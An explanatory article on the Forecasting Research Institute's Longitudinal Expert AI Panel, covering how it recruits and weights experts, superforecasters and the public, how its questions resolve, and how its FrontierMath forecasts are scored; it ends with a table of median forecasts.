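# The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel: How It Recruits Forecasters, Asks Questions and Tracks Changing Expectations

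## What the panel is and why it was set up

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a recurring survey about the future of artificial intelligence. Roughly once a month, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions and how well they do it, asks the same group of people five or six questions. FRI calls each round a wave. Each answer is a number, either the chance that an event will happen by a certain year or the size of some quantity on a certain date. Panelists also write a short rationale for each forecast. The experts are computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and policy researchers. Members of the US public also answer, as do superforecasters, who have a record of very high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, most of them about geopolitics.

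The panel is longitudinal, which means that FRI surveys the same people repeatedly. This lets FRI tell whether results changed because people changed their minds or because different people replied, which is much harder when each survey draws a new sample.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a working paper, is the fullest account of the project. It covers the method and the first three waves. Eleven of the 23 authors, including Connacher Murphy and Josh Rosenberg, work at FRI. Philip Tetlock, the University of Pennsylvania psychologist whose tournaments gave rise to the word "superforecaster", is another author and FRI's chief scientist. Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, is the corresponding author. The other ten are academics at universities including Princeton, Stanford, Berkeley and ETH Zürich, among them the computer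 scientist Arvind Narayanan and the sociologist Matthew Salganik. An academic advisory board also suggests questions for the panel.

Most of the panel's known funding comes from Open Philanthropy, which recommended a two-year grant of $1,071,000 for FRI to create it. The grant is part of Open Philanthropy's work on potential risks from advanced AI. Murphy and colleagues also thank a second funder, Craig Falls. FRI began the first wave in June 2025 and published the working paper, with results from three waves, on 10 November 2025. It plans to run the survey every month until at least mid-2028, a total of three years, while the grant covers a two-year period.

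### How to read a forecast

A probability forecast is a number between 0% and 100% for an event that either happens or doesn't. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the ninth wave, reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. Judging whether 62% was a good forecast takes many outcomes rather than one, because events that a good forecaster puts at 62% should happen about 62 times in 100.

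Many questions have a quantity or a date as the answer. For these, FRI usually asks for a quantile forecast, which consists of three values. The forecaster thinks there is a 25% chance that the true answer falls below the first value, a 50% chance that it falls below the second and a 75% chance that it falls below the third. The distance between the first and third values shows how unsure the forecaster is, which a single best guess would not show. In the ninth wave, for example, FRI asked when the US, the UK or the EU would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert's three values were 2028, 2030 and 2034.

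Nearly every LEAP result refers to "the median expert", which means the middle answer when FRI orders the experts' answers from lowest to highest, not a particular person. Each panelist gives a personal median, the 50% value, and FRI takes the median of those values across the panel. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the report on the second wave, the median expert put AI's share of US electricity consumption in 2030 at 7%, so about half the experts (after weighting) had a central estimate of 7% or less and about half had 7% or more. FRI calculates the panel's 25% and 75% values separately in the same way, so the 2028, 2030 and 2034 above may have come from three different people.

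A question resolves when its answer becomes known under its resolution criteria, the rules that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) fixes in advance. The question about restricted releases will resolve when one of the three governments takes an action that meets the criteria, or when the deadline passes. On 12 June 2026, two days after the ninth wave closed, the US government ordered a halt to foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. FRI ruled that the order did not count, although most people would see it as a government restricting an AI model. The question was about the initial release, and Anthropic had already released both models. A panelist who predicted an early restriction may feel unfairly treated, but it would be worse to decide afterwards what the question had meant.

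### Five weaknesses of earlier surveys

Researchers had been polling AI experts for more than a decade when LEAP began. Murphy and colleagues name five weaknesses in that work, and most of LEAP's design is meant to address them.

Most of the earlier surveys went to authors at the leading machine learning conferences. Those authors know how the systems work, but they aren't necessarily experts on how quickly hospitals will buy them, and those who reply may differ from those who don't. FRI recruits experts from four professions instead of one, adds superforecasters and the public for comparison, and weights the experts' answers so that respondents resemble the people on its original lists.

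One-off surveys also become outdated quickly, because they record opinion on a single date and AI changes fast. To address this, FRI surveys the same LEAP panelists repeatedly and plans to repeat some questions every year. Murphy and colleagues describe LEAP as the first continuous panel survey of AI experts, though two earlier teams had matched some of their respondents to a previous survey.

Vague questions are a subtler problem. If two people read a question differently, both can claim afterwards to have been right, and nobody can tell who forecasts well. FRI therefore writes resolution criteria and shows them to panelists before they answer. This helps a good deal, but it isn't foolproof. In the third wave, FRI had to drop a question about the use of AI in school lessons from its analysis because forecasters had read it in opposite ways.

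Earlier surveys also tended to ask about 10, 20 or 50 years ahead, and policymakers can't wait 20 years to learn which experts to trust. LEAP asks about both near and distant dates, the earliest being the end of 2025, in the hope that accuracy on the near questions will show whose long-range views deserve more weight. But an earlier FRI study of forecasts about AI and other risks found no correlation between short-term accuracy and long-term beliefs. If that holds for LEAP too, knowing which experts did well in 2027 won't help much in deciding whose forecasts for 2040 to believe.

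Forecasting is also tiring, and a participant who earns the same fee for any answer has little reason to think hard or to report an honest belief. FRI supplies background reading and historical figures with each question, pays panelists for their time, and offers prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, compared with the ten to fifteen minutes the Pew Research Center aims for in its American Trends Panel. Murphy and colleagues concede that the background material has a drawback. A crowd's median answer tends to be accurate because individual errors offset one another, but people who have just looked at the same chart are more likely to make the same error.

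### What FRI asks about

Murphy and colleagues sort the questions into five categories:

- Inputs are the things that drive AI progress, such as money, electricity and skilled staff. In the fourth wave, for instance, FRI asked how many gigawatts of very large data centres would be running worldwide by 2030.
- Capabilities are what AI systems can do, usually as a score on a benchmark, a standard test that researchers run on many systems.
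- Adoption covers who uses AI and how much. One question from the first wave is about the share of US ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars, which the median expert put at 20% for 2030.
- Impacts are effects further downstream, like jobs lost or gained, or money lost to cybercrime.
- Scenarios are bundles of outcomes that describe a whole path for the technology. The main set describes slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030.

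In the ninth and tenth waves, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also used the scenarios as conditions, asking panelists what they would expect if progress were slow and again if it were rapid. FRI's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, on the tenth wave, gives a typical pair of answers. The median expert expected 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 after slow progress, and 500,000 after rapid progress. Such pairs show how much difference a panelist thinks AI will make, which a single unconditional forecast can't. They are also harder to check, because at most one of the scenarios will happen. FRI will be able to score no more than one forecast in each pair, and will never be able to check the difference between the two.

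Questions in all five categories are either recurring or one-time. FRI plans to ask the recurring questions once a year to track changes in opinion. It uses one-time questions to respond to unforeseen events, such as a new model or a sudden policy fight. Ideas for both kinds come from academic papers, prediction websites, public statements by AI leaders and the panelists themselves. In the first wave, for example, FRI asked panelists to describe the main cognitive limitations of AI in their own words. It turned their replies into a list that included made-up facts, shallow reasoning and poor long-term memory. In the second wave, it asked what share of LEAP's experts would still call each one a serious limitation at the end of 2030.

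Murphy and colleagues see the chance to improve a question before asking it again as an advantage of a long-running panel. But if the wording changes, any change in the answers could come from the new wording as well as from changed expectations. The first question FRI repeated was about AI's impact on society by 2040, which it asked in the first wave and again in the eighth.

### The waves

The table lists the first ten waves. The themes given for waves 5 to 7 are based on the order of recent rounds in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a post on the eighth wave that lists the latest round first.

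| Wave | Theme | Survey dates | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | General AI progress | June–August 2025 | – |
| 2 | AI in science | 18 August–15 September 2025 | 277 experts, 58 superforecasters, 1,022 members of the public |
| 3 | Adoption and social effects | Complete by 10 November 2025 | About 4% fewer experts than in wave 2 |
| 4 | AI research and development | 20 November–20 December 2025 | – |
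| 5 | Security and geopolitics | Report published 23 February 2026 | – |
| 6 | Economic effects | Before 20 April 2026 | – |
| 7 | Robotics | Before 20 April 2026 | – |
| 8 | Long-term capabilities and impact | 20 April–11 May 2026 | Includes 264 experts and superforecasters who had also completed wave 1 |
| 9 | Major risks | 19 May–10 June 2026 | – |
| 10 | Benefits | 16 June–7 July 2026 | – |

Across the first three waves, 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public completed at least one survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers the fourth wave, gives medians but not the number of respondents. The same is true of the institute's posts on the ninth and tenth waves. These posts therefore don't show how many of the original panelists still answer, which matters because the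 survey's value lies in asking the same people again.

The panel ran ten waves in about thirteen months, slightly slower than the twelve a year that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had planned. The second and fourth waves stayed open for around four weeks, and the eighth, ninth and tenth for around three. AI may change too quickly for three weeks to count as a single moment, as it would in most fields of opinion research. One question in the eighth wave was about a measure from METR, a group that tests AI models: the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system can finish with 80% success. The record was an hour and a half when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a result of three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. FRI reported that the median member of the public had forecast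 three hours for the end of 2026, and the median expert 3.4. These medians mix answers from the first week, when three hours would have meant a doubling of the record, with answers from the last few days, when respondents could have looked up the new result.

FRI publishes each wave as a full report and a shorter post, and the two can leave different impressions. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) makes this complaint about the fifth wave. Good Judgment keeps the list of superforecasters from which FRI recruits, so it has a stake in how people see them. FRI had asked when AI systems would overtake superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy. Its post called superforecasters the most "bullish" group because their median answer was 2028, against 2030 for experts. The post mentioned that people debated what such a win would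 mean, but left out the reasons given in the full report. Many panelists thought the test's design favoured AI because it had many data-heavy questions and used a human score frozen in 2024. The report and the post gave the same median, but someone who read only the post could easily have taken the early date for a high opinion of AI's judgement.

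## How the panelists were recruited and weighted

FRI wanted the experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult about AI. No register of such people exists, so FRI drew up its own lists, known as a sampling frame. People who aren't on the lists don't get invited, and weighting the answers to match the lists can't correct for their absence. Murphy and colleagues accept this and call the results representative only of the people on the lists.

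Each of the four professions has its own list of people to invite. When too few people on the first version of a list accepted, FRI added more names. The first version, called the initial frame, sets the target for the weighting. The full frame also includes the people added later, whose answers count in the results but don't affect the target.

### The expert lists

FRI found most of its computer scientists by counting citations. It searched OpenAlex, a database of academic papers, for work on AI and computer vision from 2012 onwards, dropped papers with fewer than 30 citations and selected the 200 authors with the most citations in total. This ranking favours long careers, so FRI added the 100 most-cited authors among those who had published their first paper in the past 12 years, dividing each paper's citations by its age. Murphy and colleagues have citation figures for 68% of this group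 of 300, and the median among them is 137,732. The search also included papers on peripheral topics, such as mineral prospecting and earthquake warnings, and a much-cited author in those areas may have no particular view on where AI is heading.

To find younger researchers, FRI ranked papers from NeurIPS and ICLR, two leading machine learning conferences, by their review scores. Reviewers there rate each paper and state how confident they are in the rating. FRI multiplied each rating by the reviewer's confidence, added up the results for all N reviewers of a paper and divided by N to the power of 0.9. This divisor is slightly smaller than the N used for a plain average, which favours papers with more reviews. If every reviewer gives a rating of 8 with a confidence of 4, a paper with three reviews scores 35.7 and a paper with four scores 36.8. FRI invited the first authors of the top papers,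 or the next author if it couldn't find contact details, and took more names from recent years than from earlier ones. Later it added more names from the citation rankings, plus the top eight AI professors at each of ten leading universities.

FRI also chose most of the economists by citation counts, but with a lower threshold. It searched RePEc, a database of economics publications, for papers on technological change that mentioned AI in the title, abstract or keywords, and ranked the authors by citations per year. A broader search on innovation and growth added 57 people, seven more than FRI had meant to invite, because of a clerical error. FRI then kept only people who had at least 400 citations or worked at a top-50 economics institution, which left 323. Many of them work outside universities, at places like the OECD and the US Census Bureau. Another 60 came from the US Economic Experts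 Panel, a group of prominent economists from across the discipline. FRI later added speakers and attendees from events on the economics of AI held since 2022, either online or in the United States. The organisers included Brookings, several Federal Reserve banks and OpenAI.

Industry experts were harder to identify because few companies publish lists of their technical staff. FRI ranked AI labs in two ways, by the computing power used to train their models and by their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' answers. From each ranking, it sought ten contributors to recent models at each of the top five labs and six at each of the next ten. That made a target of 220 people across both rankings, of whom FRI found 209. Most of the top labs are American, but Alibaba and DeepSeek are also among them.

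FRI also wanted 550 engineers and researchers from the 30 best-funded private AI companies, such as Databricks, Waymo and Anduril, but found 370. Crunchbase, the financial database it used, had no contact details for staff at ten of the companies, including three of the ten best funded. The 180 missing people would all have come from those ten companies.

To recruit policy researchers, FRI merged two directories of think tanks that work on AI, which gave it 62 think tanks or AI programmes within larger ones. It picked five researchers at random from each, or fewer where there weren't five. When replies were slow, it drew 20 more names from each institution where at most 10% had responded, and ten more where the rate was between 10% and 20%. This raises the number of panelists from those institutions, but they are still the few researchers there who wanted to take part.

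FRI also invited research staff from Epoch AI, a non-profit that collects data on AI trends, but left them out when calculating the weighting targets. Epoch runs FrontierMath, a mathematics test that appears in LEAP's questions. Panelists can skip a question if they have inside information, and several have done so.

FRI also recruited from two sources that were not limited to one profession. One was the 173 people *TIME* magazine named among the 100 most influential in AI in 2023 or 2024. FRI sorted them into the four professions and left out the few who did not fit any. Twelve of the 173 are on the panel.

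FRI also asked invitees to recommend two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with, which produced 172 more invitees. Asking for people they disagree with is a sensible precaution against a panel of friends, although those people may well move in the same circles. Recommended people had to meet the criteria for one of the lists or have more than 1,000 citations (300 for junior researchers). Only seven of those who enrolled did not meet these requirements.

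### Who accepted

The table shows how many people in each field completed at least one of the first three surveys. The take-up rate is that number as a share of the full frame.

| Field | Initial frame | Full frame | Participants | Take-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 454 | 719 | 61 | 8% |
| Economics | 391 | 773 | 66 | 9% |
| Industry | 561 | 1,640 | 57 | 3% |
| Policy | 367 | 881 | 96 | 11% |
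| All | 1,773 | 4,013 | 280 | 7% |

Industry has by far the lowest rate, even though FRI added more than a thousand names to its list. Money may be part of the reason. FRI pays experts $2,000 for a full year of surveys, or about $167 per survey. That is generous for 44 minutes' work but probably not enough to tempt a researcher at a leading lab. Lab staff may also worry about giving away what they know.

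The table includes 280 participants, while the full panel has 339 experts. Murphy and colleagues divide the full panel into 76 computer scientists, 76 industry staff, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The two counts differ partly because they classify experts differently. The table groups people by the list on which FRI found them, and the larger count groups them by the job they reported when they enrolled. A well-cited academic who has since moved to an AI company is a computer scientist in the table and an industry expert in the larger count.

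Moving people between fields can't change the total, though, so the other 59 probably came from outside the four lists, most likely from the 172 people whom other invitees recommended. If all 59 came from that group, about a third of the recommended people took part, and about one expert in six was invited because another invitee recommended them.

The relabelling matters most for the industry group. Of its 76 members, 20 work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and another 21 have ties to other leading labs or well-funded AI companies. The other 35 came from the computer science lists, recommendations or other routes. LEAP's "industry" results therefore only partly reflect the views of people at the companies that build the largest models.

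Policy researchers are the biggest group, at 35% of the experts. Their share was the same in the second wave, when LEAP had answers from 277 experts, 97 of them policy researchers. Well over half of the policy researchers work at just 17 organisations, which range from Brookings and RAND to AI Now and the Future of Life Institute.

### Superforecasters and the public

In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, FRI's Matt Reynolds describes two ways to become a superforecaster. Most superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. The others qualified through Good Judgment, which holds open tournaments and certifies a small number of the most accurate participants.

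FRI invited 67 superforecasters, and 60 (90%) took part. They earn half the experts' fee and spend about twice as long on each survey, with a median of 90 minutes. They have long-standing ties to FRI, and one of them, Dan Mayland, is a co-author of the working paper. FRI doesn't weight their answers. Few of those invited declined, so there is little nonresponse to correct for, and the group was picked for accuracy rather than to represent a wider population.

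The public sample has a less obvious weakness, which is that FRI initially chose people for their persistence. It first invited about 2,600 people through CloudResearch Connect, a platform for paid survey-takers. They had taken part in earlier FRI studies and had stuck with demanding projects that lasted several weeks. Republicans over 50 and people without a college degree were underrepresented in this group, so FRI then recruited more of them. About 1,400 people took part. They earn $8 a survey and spend a median of 29 minutes on each one.

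FRI weights their answers to match the US population by age, gender, race or ethnicity, household income, education and party. But most of the sample chose to spend weeks on forecasting studies, so even after weighting they may well know more about AI than their neighbours do, or at least have more patience with questions about it. If so, the gap between experts and ordinary Americans could be wider than it appears in LEAP's figures.

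Murphy and colleagues checked whether the public's forecasts differ from the experts' only because some people didn't understand the questions or didn't try. They used earlier forecasts on 24 short-term questions to split 832 members of the public into a more accurate half and a less accurate half. On 68 LEAP forecasts related to AI progress, the two groups' answers were statistically indistinguishable in 50% of cases. The more accurate group expected less progress in 28% and more in 22%, so poor forecasting skill doesn't seem to push the public's answers in any one direction. FRI also removes people for lack of effort if they average under 15 minutes a survey and write fewer than ten words per rationale. In the first three waves, it removed two experts and 35 members of the public.

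### How the weighting works

The experts who accepted differ from those on the initial lists. The largest difference FRI can measure is in ties to Effective Altruism. About 14% of invitees had ties to the movement, compared with 28% of respondents. Effective Altruism tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and many of its members take a strong interest in the risks of AI.

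Murphy and colleagues define ties to Effective Altruism broadly. A person counts if they or their employer have had funding from the movement, if they endorse or identify with it, or if they work on AI safety or catastrophic risks. A safety researcher who dislikes the movement would still count. Some of the gap may also come from how these ties were measured, because people who enrol can tell FRI about their sympathies, unlike people who never reply.

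To correct for differences like this, FRI gives each respondent a weight. Suppose 28 of 100 respondents have ties to the movement, and FRI wants those 28 to count as 14 people and the other 72 to count as 86. Each of the 28 then gets a weight of 14 ÷ 28, or 0.5, and each of the others gets 86 ÷ 72, or about 1.19.

With several traits the sums get harder, because fixing one can upset another. The usual solution in opinion polling is raking, which adjusts the weights for one trait at a time and goes round again until all the totals fit. FRI also has too few people from the top AI labs, by which it means the ten behind the 20 models that used the most computing power in training. They were 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents. Suppose that eight of the 100 respondents work at such labs, and that two of the eight also have ties to Effective Altruism. (The overlap is invented, but the other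 shares are real.)

After the first adjustment, the eight lab employees count as 8.2 people. They should count as 18, so their weights go up by a factor of 2.2 and everyone else's go down by a factor of 0.89. Now the people with ties to Effective Altruism count as 13.8 instead of 14, so their weights need a small increase, and the rest need a smaller cut. At that point the lab employees count as 18.0 people, and both totals are right to one decimal place. The final weights are:

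| | Works at a top lab | Works elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Ties to Effective Altruism | 1.12 (2 people) | 0.45 (26 people) |
| No such ties | 2.63 (6 people) | 1.06 (66 people) |

The weighted median is the forecast at which the weights, added up from the lowest forecast, reach half their total. A forecast from a lab employee without ties to the movement has nearly six times the weight of one from a movement member who works elsewhere.

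This weighting makes the result depend heavily on six people who may not be typical of their colleagues. A standard approximation of the effective sample size divides the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights. By that measure, these 100 respondents provide about as much information as 81 unweighted ones.

FRI rakes the expert sample on eight traits. Besides lab employment and ties to Effective Altruism, they are field, age, gender, continent, education and years of experience. Here is how the first wave's respondents compared with the target:

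| Trait | Target | Before weighting | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties to Effective Altruism | 14% | 28% | 12% |
| Works at a top AI lab | 18% | 8% | 16% |
| Lives in North America | 60% | 67% | 62% |
| Average age | 40 | 37 | 40 |
| Average years of experience | 14 | 12 | 13 |
| Has a postgraduate degree | 75% | 77% | 79% |

Raking normally continues until every total matches, so the small misses are a little puzzling. The share with a postgraduate degree even moved further from its target. FRI may have lacked data on some respondents or capped the weights, though none of the misses is big enough to matter much. The choice of target matters more, because three-fifths of the people on the initial lists live in North America and only 14% in Asia, and weighting to those lists keeps the results close to those proportions.

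When weighting by field, FRI gives each of the four professions 25% of the total weight instead of using the make-up of its lists. If field were the only trait, each policy researcher would get a weight of about 0.7 and each economist about 1.25. There is no correct mix of economists and computer scientists, so an equal split is as defensible as any. The choice also makes little difference, since the four groups give similar forecasts.

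### What the sensitivity test shows

Murphy and colleagues tested the effect of weighting by comparing the median forecasts with and without weights. They divided each difference by the standard deviation of the unweighted forecasts to put questions about dollars and percentages on the same scale. Among experts, the median shift was zero in each of the first three waves. The largest fall was 0.38 standard deviations, in the second wave, and the largest rise was 0.28, in the third. Shifts in the public's medians ranged from −0.21 to +0.15. They conclude that weighting does not change their main findings.

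That seems right for the headline results, but the largest shifts aren't trivial. If experts' answers to a question had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a shift of −0.38 standard deviations would lower the median by 7.6 points. Anyone who relies on a single LEAP forecast should check both its weighted and unweighted versions.

A typical shift of zero is also less impressive than it sounds, because medians are hard to move. Even if every panelist with ties to Effective Altruism gave a higher forecast than every panelist without them, halving the first group's weight would only move the reported median from the 50th percentile of the unweighted answers to the 42nd. If the answers followed a bell curve, that would be a shift of about 0.2 standard deviations.

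So the test can't show whether people from the movement forecast differently from everyone else. But the arithmetic shows that their overrepresentation can't have distorted the medians very much, which should reassure anyone who suspects that they dominate the panel. Other statistics could be distorted more. In the same imaginary case, the 75th-percentile answer would drop to what had been the 63rd-percentile answer, and Murphy and colleagues' test covers only medians. Their statistical comparisons between groups use unweighted answers.

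Differences that FRI can't observe are a bigger problem. Most public criticism of LEAP has been about how FRI words its questions and reports the answers. The clearest doubts about who is on the panel come from Murphy and colleagues themselves, who concede that experts outside their lists may think differently and that the traits they weight on may not capture all the variation in opinion. Panelists who drop out between waves could add to the bias.

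Weighting can't help here. Suppose 1,000 computer scientists are identical on all eight traits, and half of them expect rapid AI progress. If 10% of that half reply to FRI's invitation and 5% of the other half do, the panel gets 50 people who expect rapid progress and 25 who don't. All 75 get the same weight because they have the same traits, so the panel's results would show two-thirds of computer scientists expecting rapid progress instead of half. Nothing in the data would reveal the mistake. With an overall take-up rate of 7%, even a small difference in willingness to reply could have a large effect on who ends up on the panel.

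It is unknown whether this has happened in LEAP, but there are signs of it in earlier surveys. Murphy and colleagues cite a 2014 poll by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in which researchers in theoretical AI were more likely to reply and more worried about AI's effects. They also cite a 2018 study by Katja Grace and others, in which the people who replied had spent less time in the field and had fewer citations. Such people tended to be more optimistic about when AI would match humans.

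FRI does weight for years of experience. It doesn't weight for citations, because Murphy and colleagues see no clear difference in prominence between invitees and respondents. For example, top-cited computer scientists on the panel average 120,000 citations, against 148,000 for those invited. But this compares averages within an elite group, which reveals little about how many of its members joined. The 200 most-cited authors made up about 44% of the initial computer science list, but only ten of the panel's 76 computer scientists (13%) are among them. The median computer scientist on the panel has 7,100 citations. A few of the most-cited authors may be in the industry group instead, because FRI classifies people by their current jobs, but it would take many of them to explain the difference.

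## A question with a measurable answer: the FrontierMath test

Judging a forecast's accuracy requires a known outcome. In the first question of the first wave, FRI asked panelists for the highest score that any AI model would reach on FrontierMath, a test of several hundred hard mathematics problems, by 1 January of 2026, 2028 and 2031. The first date has passed, so the forecasts for 2026 can be checked against scores published by Epoch AI, which runs the test.

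Epoch developed the FrontierMath test with more than 60 mathematicians (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, *FrontierMath*, 2024). A typical problem takes a specialist hours or days. Each answer is a large number or a complicated mathematical object, so a computer can check it and a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right. Epoch tested six leading models when FrontierMath came out in November 2024, and none solved more than 2% of the problems.

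### What panelists saw

Panelists answered on a survey platform called Quorum. The question came with a short description of the test and its three tiers of difficulty. Tier 1 contains a quarter of the problems, at about the level of a top undergraduate or a mathematics olympiad. Tier 2 contains half and requires a serious graduate-level background. Tier 3 contains the remaining quarter and requires an expert in the right area. Epoch was then adding a fourth tier of problems that could take weeks or months to solve, and FRI told panelists to leave it out.

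FRI also gave panelists a baseline. As of 16 April 2025, the best score in Epoch's tests was 19%, by OpenAI's o4-mini. In March, OpenAI's o3-mini had solved 15.6% of Tier 1, 6.8% of Tier 2 and 5.8% of Tier 3. Panelists could calculate from the tier sizes that o3-mini had solved about 9% overall, roughly half of o4-mini's score.

Panelists entered their forecasts by dragging points on a chart or typing numbers into boxes. They gave 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles for each of three dates and wrote a rationale. They could change their answers for a short time after the wave opened, and FRI uses the last version.

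The page also explained how FRI would settle the question. Normally FRI takes the score that Epoch reports, and a member of FRI's staff confirms it. Murphy and colleagues list three situations in which that wouldn't work:

- Epoch might change the problems, other than by adding Tier 4. FRI would then pay Epoch or another contractor to test leading models on the version from April 2025.
- Nobody might publish a score in the year before the date, for instance because models already scored above 90% and the test had stopped being informative. FRI would then settle the question with at least three experts in AI evaluation from outside the panel. It would do the same if nobody could run the April 2025 version.
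- A model might have trained on the problems and scored much higher as a result. FRI could then adjust or disqualify the score.

The last rule is the vaguest, since it doesn't state how much evidence FRI would need or how it would calculate the adjustment. The rule could easily matter, because Besiroglu and colleagues disclose that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the questions. OpenAI has the text of those questions and all but 50 of the solutions. This doesn't mean it trained on them, but a panelist who expected an OpenAI model to hold the record had to guess whether FRI would make an adjustment and how large it would be.

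### How FRI cleans the answers

The survey form rejects impossible entries, but panelists can sometimes edit a forecast after it has passed the check, so FRI checks again. It changes percentages below 0 to 0 and percentages above 100 to 100. If a panelist's three values are in the wrong order, such as a 25% value above the 50% value, FRI drops that person's forecast for the question.

For FrontierMath, FRI also raises any forecast below 19% to 19%, because the best score so far can't go down. This barely changes the median, since a forecast of 10% is in the lower half of the answers whether or not FRI raises it, but it affects an average more. It also hides a probable misunderstanding, because someone who entered 10% may have been thinking of a typical model instead of the best one. Dropping these forecasts would have been just as defensible. The rule probably affected few forecasts, since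 FRI's checks change or remove less than 1% of forecasts across all the questions.

In a separate step, FRI removes careless panelists, defined as those who both finish surveys quickly and write very short rationales. Speed alone is not enough because some panelists finish quickly for legitimate reasons, such as skipping a question on which they have inside information. In the first three waves, FRI removed 0.5% of the experts and 2.5% of the public.

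### How the quantile score works

FRI scores quantile forecasts with a formula called pinball loss, which gives each of the three values a penalty, so a lower total is better. In the formula, *q* is the forecast, *x* is the true answer and *p* is the quantile being forecast (0.25, 0.5 or 0.75).

- If *x* is at or above *q*, the penalty is *p* × (*x* − *q*).
- If *x* is below *q*, the penalty is (1 − *p*) × (*q* − *x*).

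For the 25% value, the penalty is 0.75 for each point of overestimation and 0.25 for each point of underestimation. For the 75% value these penalties are reversed, and for the 50% value both are 0.5.

Suppose a panelist gives 25%, 35% and 50% for January 2026, and the best score turns out to be 41%. (Both the panelist and the result are invented.)

| Value | Forecast | Error | Cost per point | Penalty |
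|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25 | 16 too low | 0.25 | 4.00 |
| 50% | 35 | 6 too low | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| 75% | 50 | 9 too high | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| Total | | | | 9.25 |

A second panelist with the same central forecast but much more confidence in it might give 33%, 35% and 37%. Their total penalty is only 8.00, even though the result is outside their range. If the best score had been 60%, the confident panelist's penalty would have been 36.50 and the cautious one's 28.75. The narrow forecast has the lower penalty when the result is between about 28% and 42%, and the higher penalty otherwise. We therefore can't tell from one question whether a panelist knew more or was overconfident and lucky.

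Over many questions, panelists do best by giving the values they believe. For example, a panelist who thinks there is a 40% chance that the score will be below 30% should enter less than 30% as the 25% value. Lowering the entry from 30% by one point reduces the penalty by 0.75 if the score is below the entry, for an average reduction of 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30. It increases the penalty by 0.25 if the score is higher, for an average increase of 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. The panelist should keep lowering the entry until they think the chance of a score below it is 25%, where the average reduction and increase cancel out at 0.1875 each.

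The same argument works for any quantile. If *F* is the probability the panelist assigns to a result below *q*, raising *q* slightly changes the expected penalty at a rate of (1 − *p*) × *F* − *p* × (1 − *F*), which simplifies to *F* − *p*. The expected penalty falls while *F* is less than *p* and rises once *F* is greater, so it is smallest where the two are equal. This makes the formula a proper scoring rule, meaning that people expect their best score when they state what they believe. FRI also uses proper scoring rules for its other questions: the Brier score for probabilities and squared error for single estimates.

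### Prizes can reward extreme forecasts

A proper score encourages honesty only if panelists aim for the best expected score. A prize for finishing first may lead them to aim for the best chance of winning instead. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that large prizes for the top performers can encourage more extreme forecasts.

Suppose, for example, that 100 panelists all believe the quartiles in the table above, and that there is a single prize for the lowest penalty. If everyone is honest, each has a 1% chance of winning. But a panelist who enters 60% for all three values will beat the other 99 if the result is above about 50.4%, which the panelist believes has nearly a 25% chance of happening. If the result is 41%, the panelist's penalty will be 28.50 instead of 9.25, but the larger penalty doesn't matter to the panelist because everyone except the winner gets nothing.

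Other forecasting contests have this problem too. Witkowski (2021) notes in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that forecasters are rarely paid by proper score outside experiments, and that most real contests rank them instead. Judging people on many questions helps, because a gambler then has to be lucky more than once. It may help less in LEAP than elsewhere, because so many of its questions depend on how fast AI improves. If progress were rapid, someone who had exaggerated every forecast in that direction could win on most of them at once.

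How much this matters depends on the size of the prizes and how FRI awards them. FRI plans to put scores from different questions on a common scale, so that a hard question or one with large numbers doesn't dominate, but Murphy and colleagues left the full method for a later update. They promise that answering a question will never reduce a panelist's chance of a prize. People who join late have fewer chances to win.

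FRI also awards prizes for the best rationales in each wave. Human judges and language models score the rationales, and FRI keeps the criteria secret so that panelists can't write to fit them. FRI can award these prizes before the outcome is known, which gives panelists a reason to think carefully now about a question on 2031, though a persuasive rationale can still accompany a bad forecast.

### Pay and effort

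Most panelists can count only on the fixed fee.

| Group | Fee per survey | Median time | Fee per hour at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | $166.67 | 44 minutes | $227 |
| Superforecasters | $83.33 | 90 minutes | $56 |
| Public | $8.00 | 29 minutes | $17 |

The true hourly rates are probably lower, because the survey's timer stops when a panelist leaves the page, even to look something up. FRI tells experts to expect a survey of 30 to 40 minutes, and the typical expert spends slightly longer.

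Superforecasters also write more, despite their lower rate of pay. In the first three waves, 47% of their rationales were longer than 100 words, compared with 25% of the experts'. Money evidently isn't their main reason for trying hard. They may enjoy forecasting or care about their reputation for it. Length is a crude measure of effort, though, and experts may need fewer words to explain something they work on every day.

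### The forecasts and the first result

These are the median 25%, 50% and 75% values for each date:

| Deadline | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 23%, 31%, 41% | 20%, 27%, 35% |
| End of 2027 | 38%, 55%, 70% | 28%, 38%, 50% |
| End of 2030 | 52%, 75%, 93% | 36%, 50%, 65% |

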